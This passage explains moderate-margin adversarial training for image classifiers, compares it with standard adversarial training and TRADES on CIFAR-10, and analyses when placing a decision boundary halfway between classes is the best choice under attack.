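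Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, blame the use of one attack size for all training images. A large perturbation of an image that is already near the boundary can end up among ordinary images of another class, and training then pulls the boundary over them. In their method, misclassified images get no perturbation and the others get 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels, depending on how far they seem to be from the boundary. (Ding and colleagues also choose a size for each image, but with the aim of enlarging margins.)

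They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 47.7 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 48.3 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method | 86.0 | 47.3 |
| Moderate-margin training | 85.3 | 48.5 |

Both methods for limiting margins raised clean accuracy by about two points with little change in robustness. Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training is therefore avoidable. On SVHN, moderate-margin training again had the highest clean accuracy, but TRADES was 1.3 points more robust.

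Moderate-margin training also uses a different loss and a teacher network, so its gain may not come from the margins alone. Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of attack size in one experiment. When they gave more images the smallest perturbation, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.7%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 55.6% to 52.1%. Past a certain point, smaller margins reduce robustness.

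### When halfway is a sensible choice

One argument for the midpoint is that nobody knows the attack size in advance. Suppose every input of one class is at −1 or below and every input of the other is at 1 or above, with some inputs at both edges. A threshold at 0 has no robust error against any attack smaller than 1, but a threshold at 0.3 fails against an attack of size 0.8. For attack sizes below 1, no threshold does better than the midpoint, and every other threshold does worse for some of them. In more than one dimension, the argument holds only if the boundary is equally far from both classes everywhere, not just on one line between them.

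The argument fails for larger attacks. If all the inputs are at −1 and 1 and the attack size is 1.2, attacks can push inputs from both classes across the midpoint, while a threshold at 0.5 still protects the class at −1. The midpoint is the safe choice only when the gap between the classes is more than twice the largest attack that matters.

If two overlapping classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the midpoint gives them equal robust errors at every attack size. Moving the boundary lowers one class's error but raises the other's, so the midpoint minimises the higher of the two. Finding it doesn't require knowing the attack size or the class frequencies. When the spreads are unequal, the threshold that equalises the robust errors depends on the attack size. For the narrow and wide classes, it is −0.6(1 − ε). At ε = 0.2, this threshold is −0.48 and each class has a robust error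 of 5.5%. At the midpoint, the wide class's robust error would be 15.9%.

A gap between classes that is wider than the attack requires also makes a robust boundary easier to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear classifiers that requires four times as many samples when the margin left after allowing for the attack is halved.

Judging by the distances between its images, CIFAR-10 meets the gap condition at 8/255. Its ten classes are also the same size, and the usual tests count all mistakes equally, so the midpoint is a reasonable target there. In screening for a rare disease, however, missing a case usually does more harm than a false alarm, and the few known cases may not show how varied the disease is. Both are reasons to place the boundary farther from the known cases than from the healthy examples.
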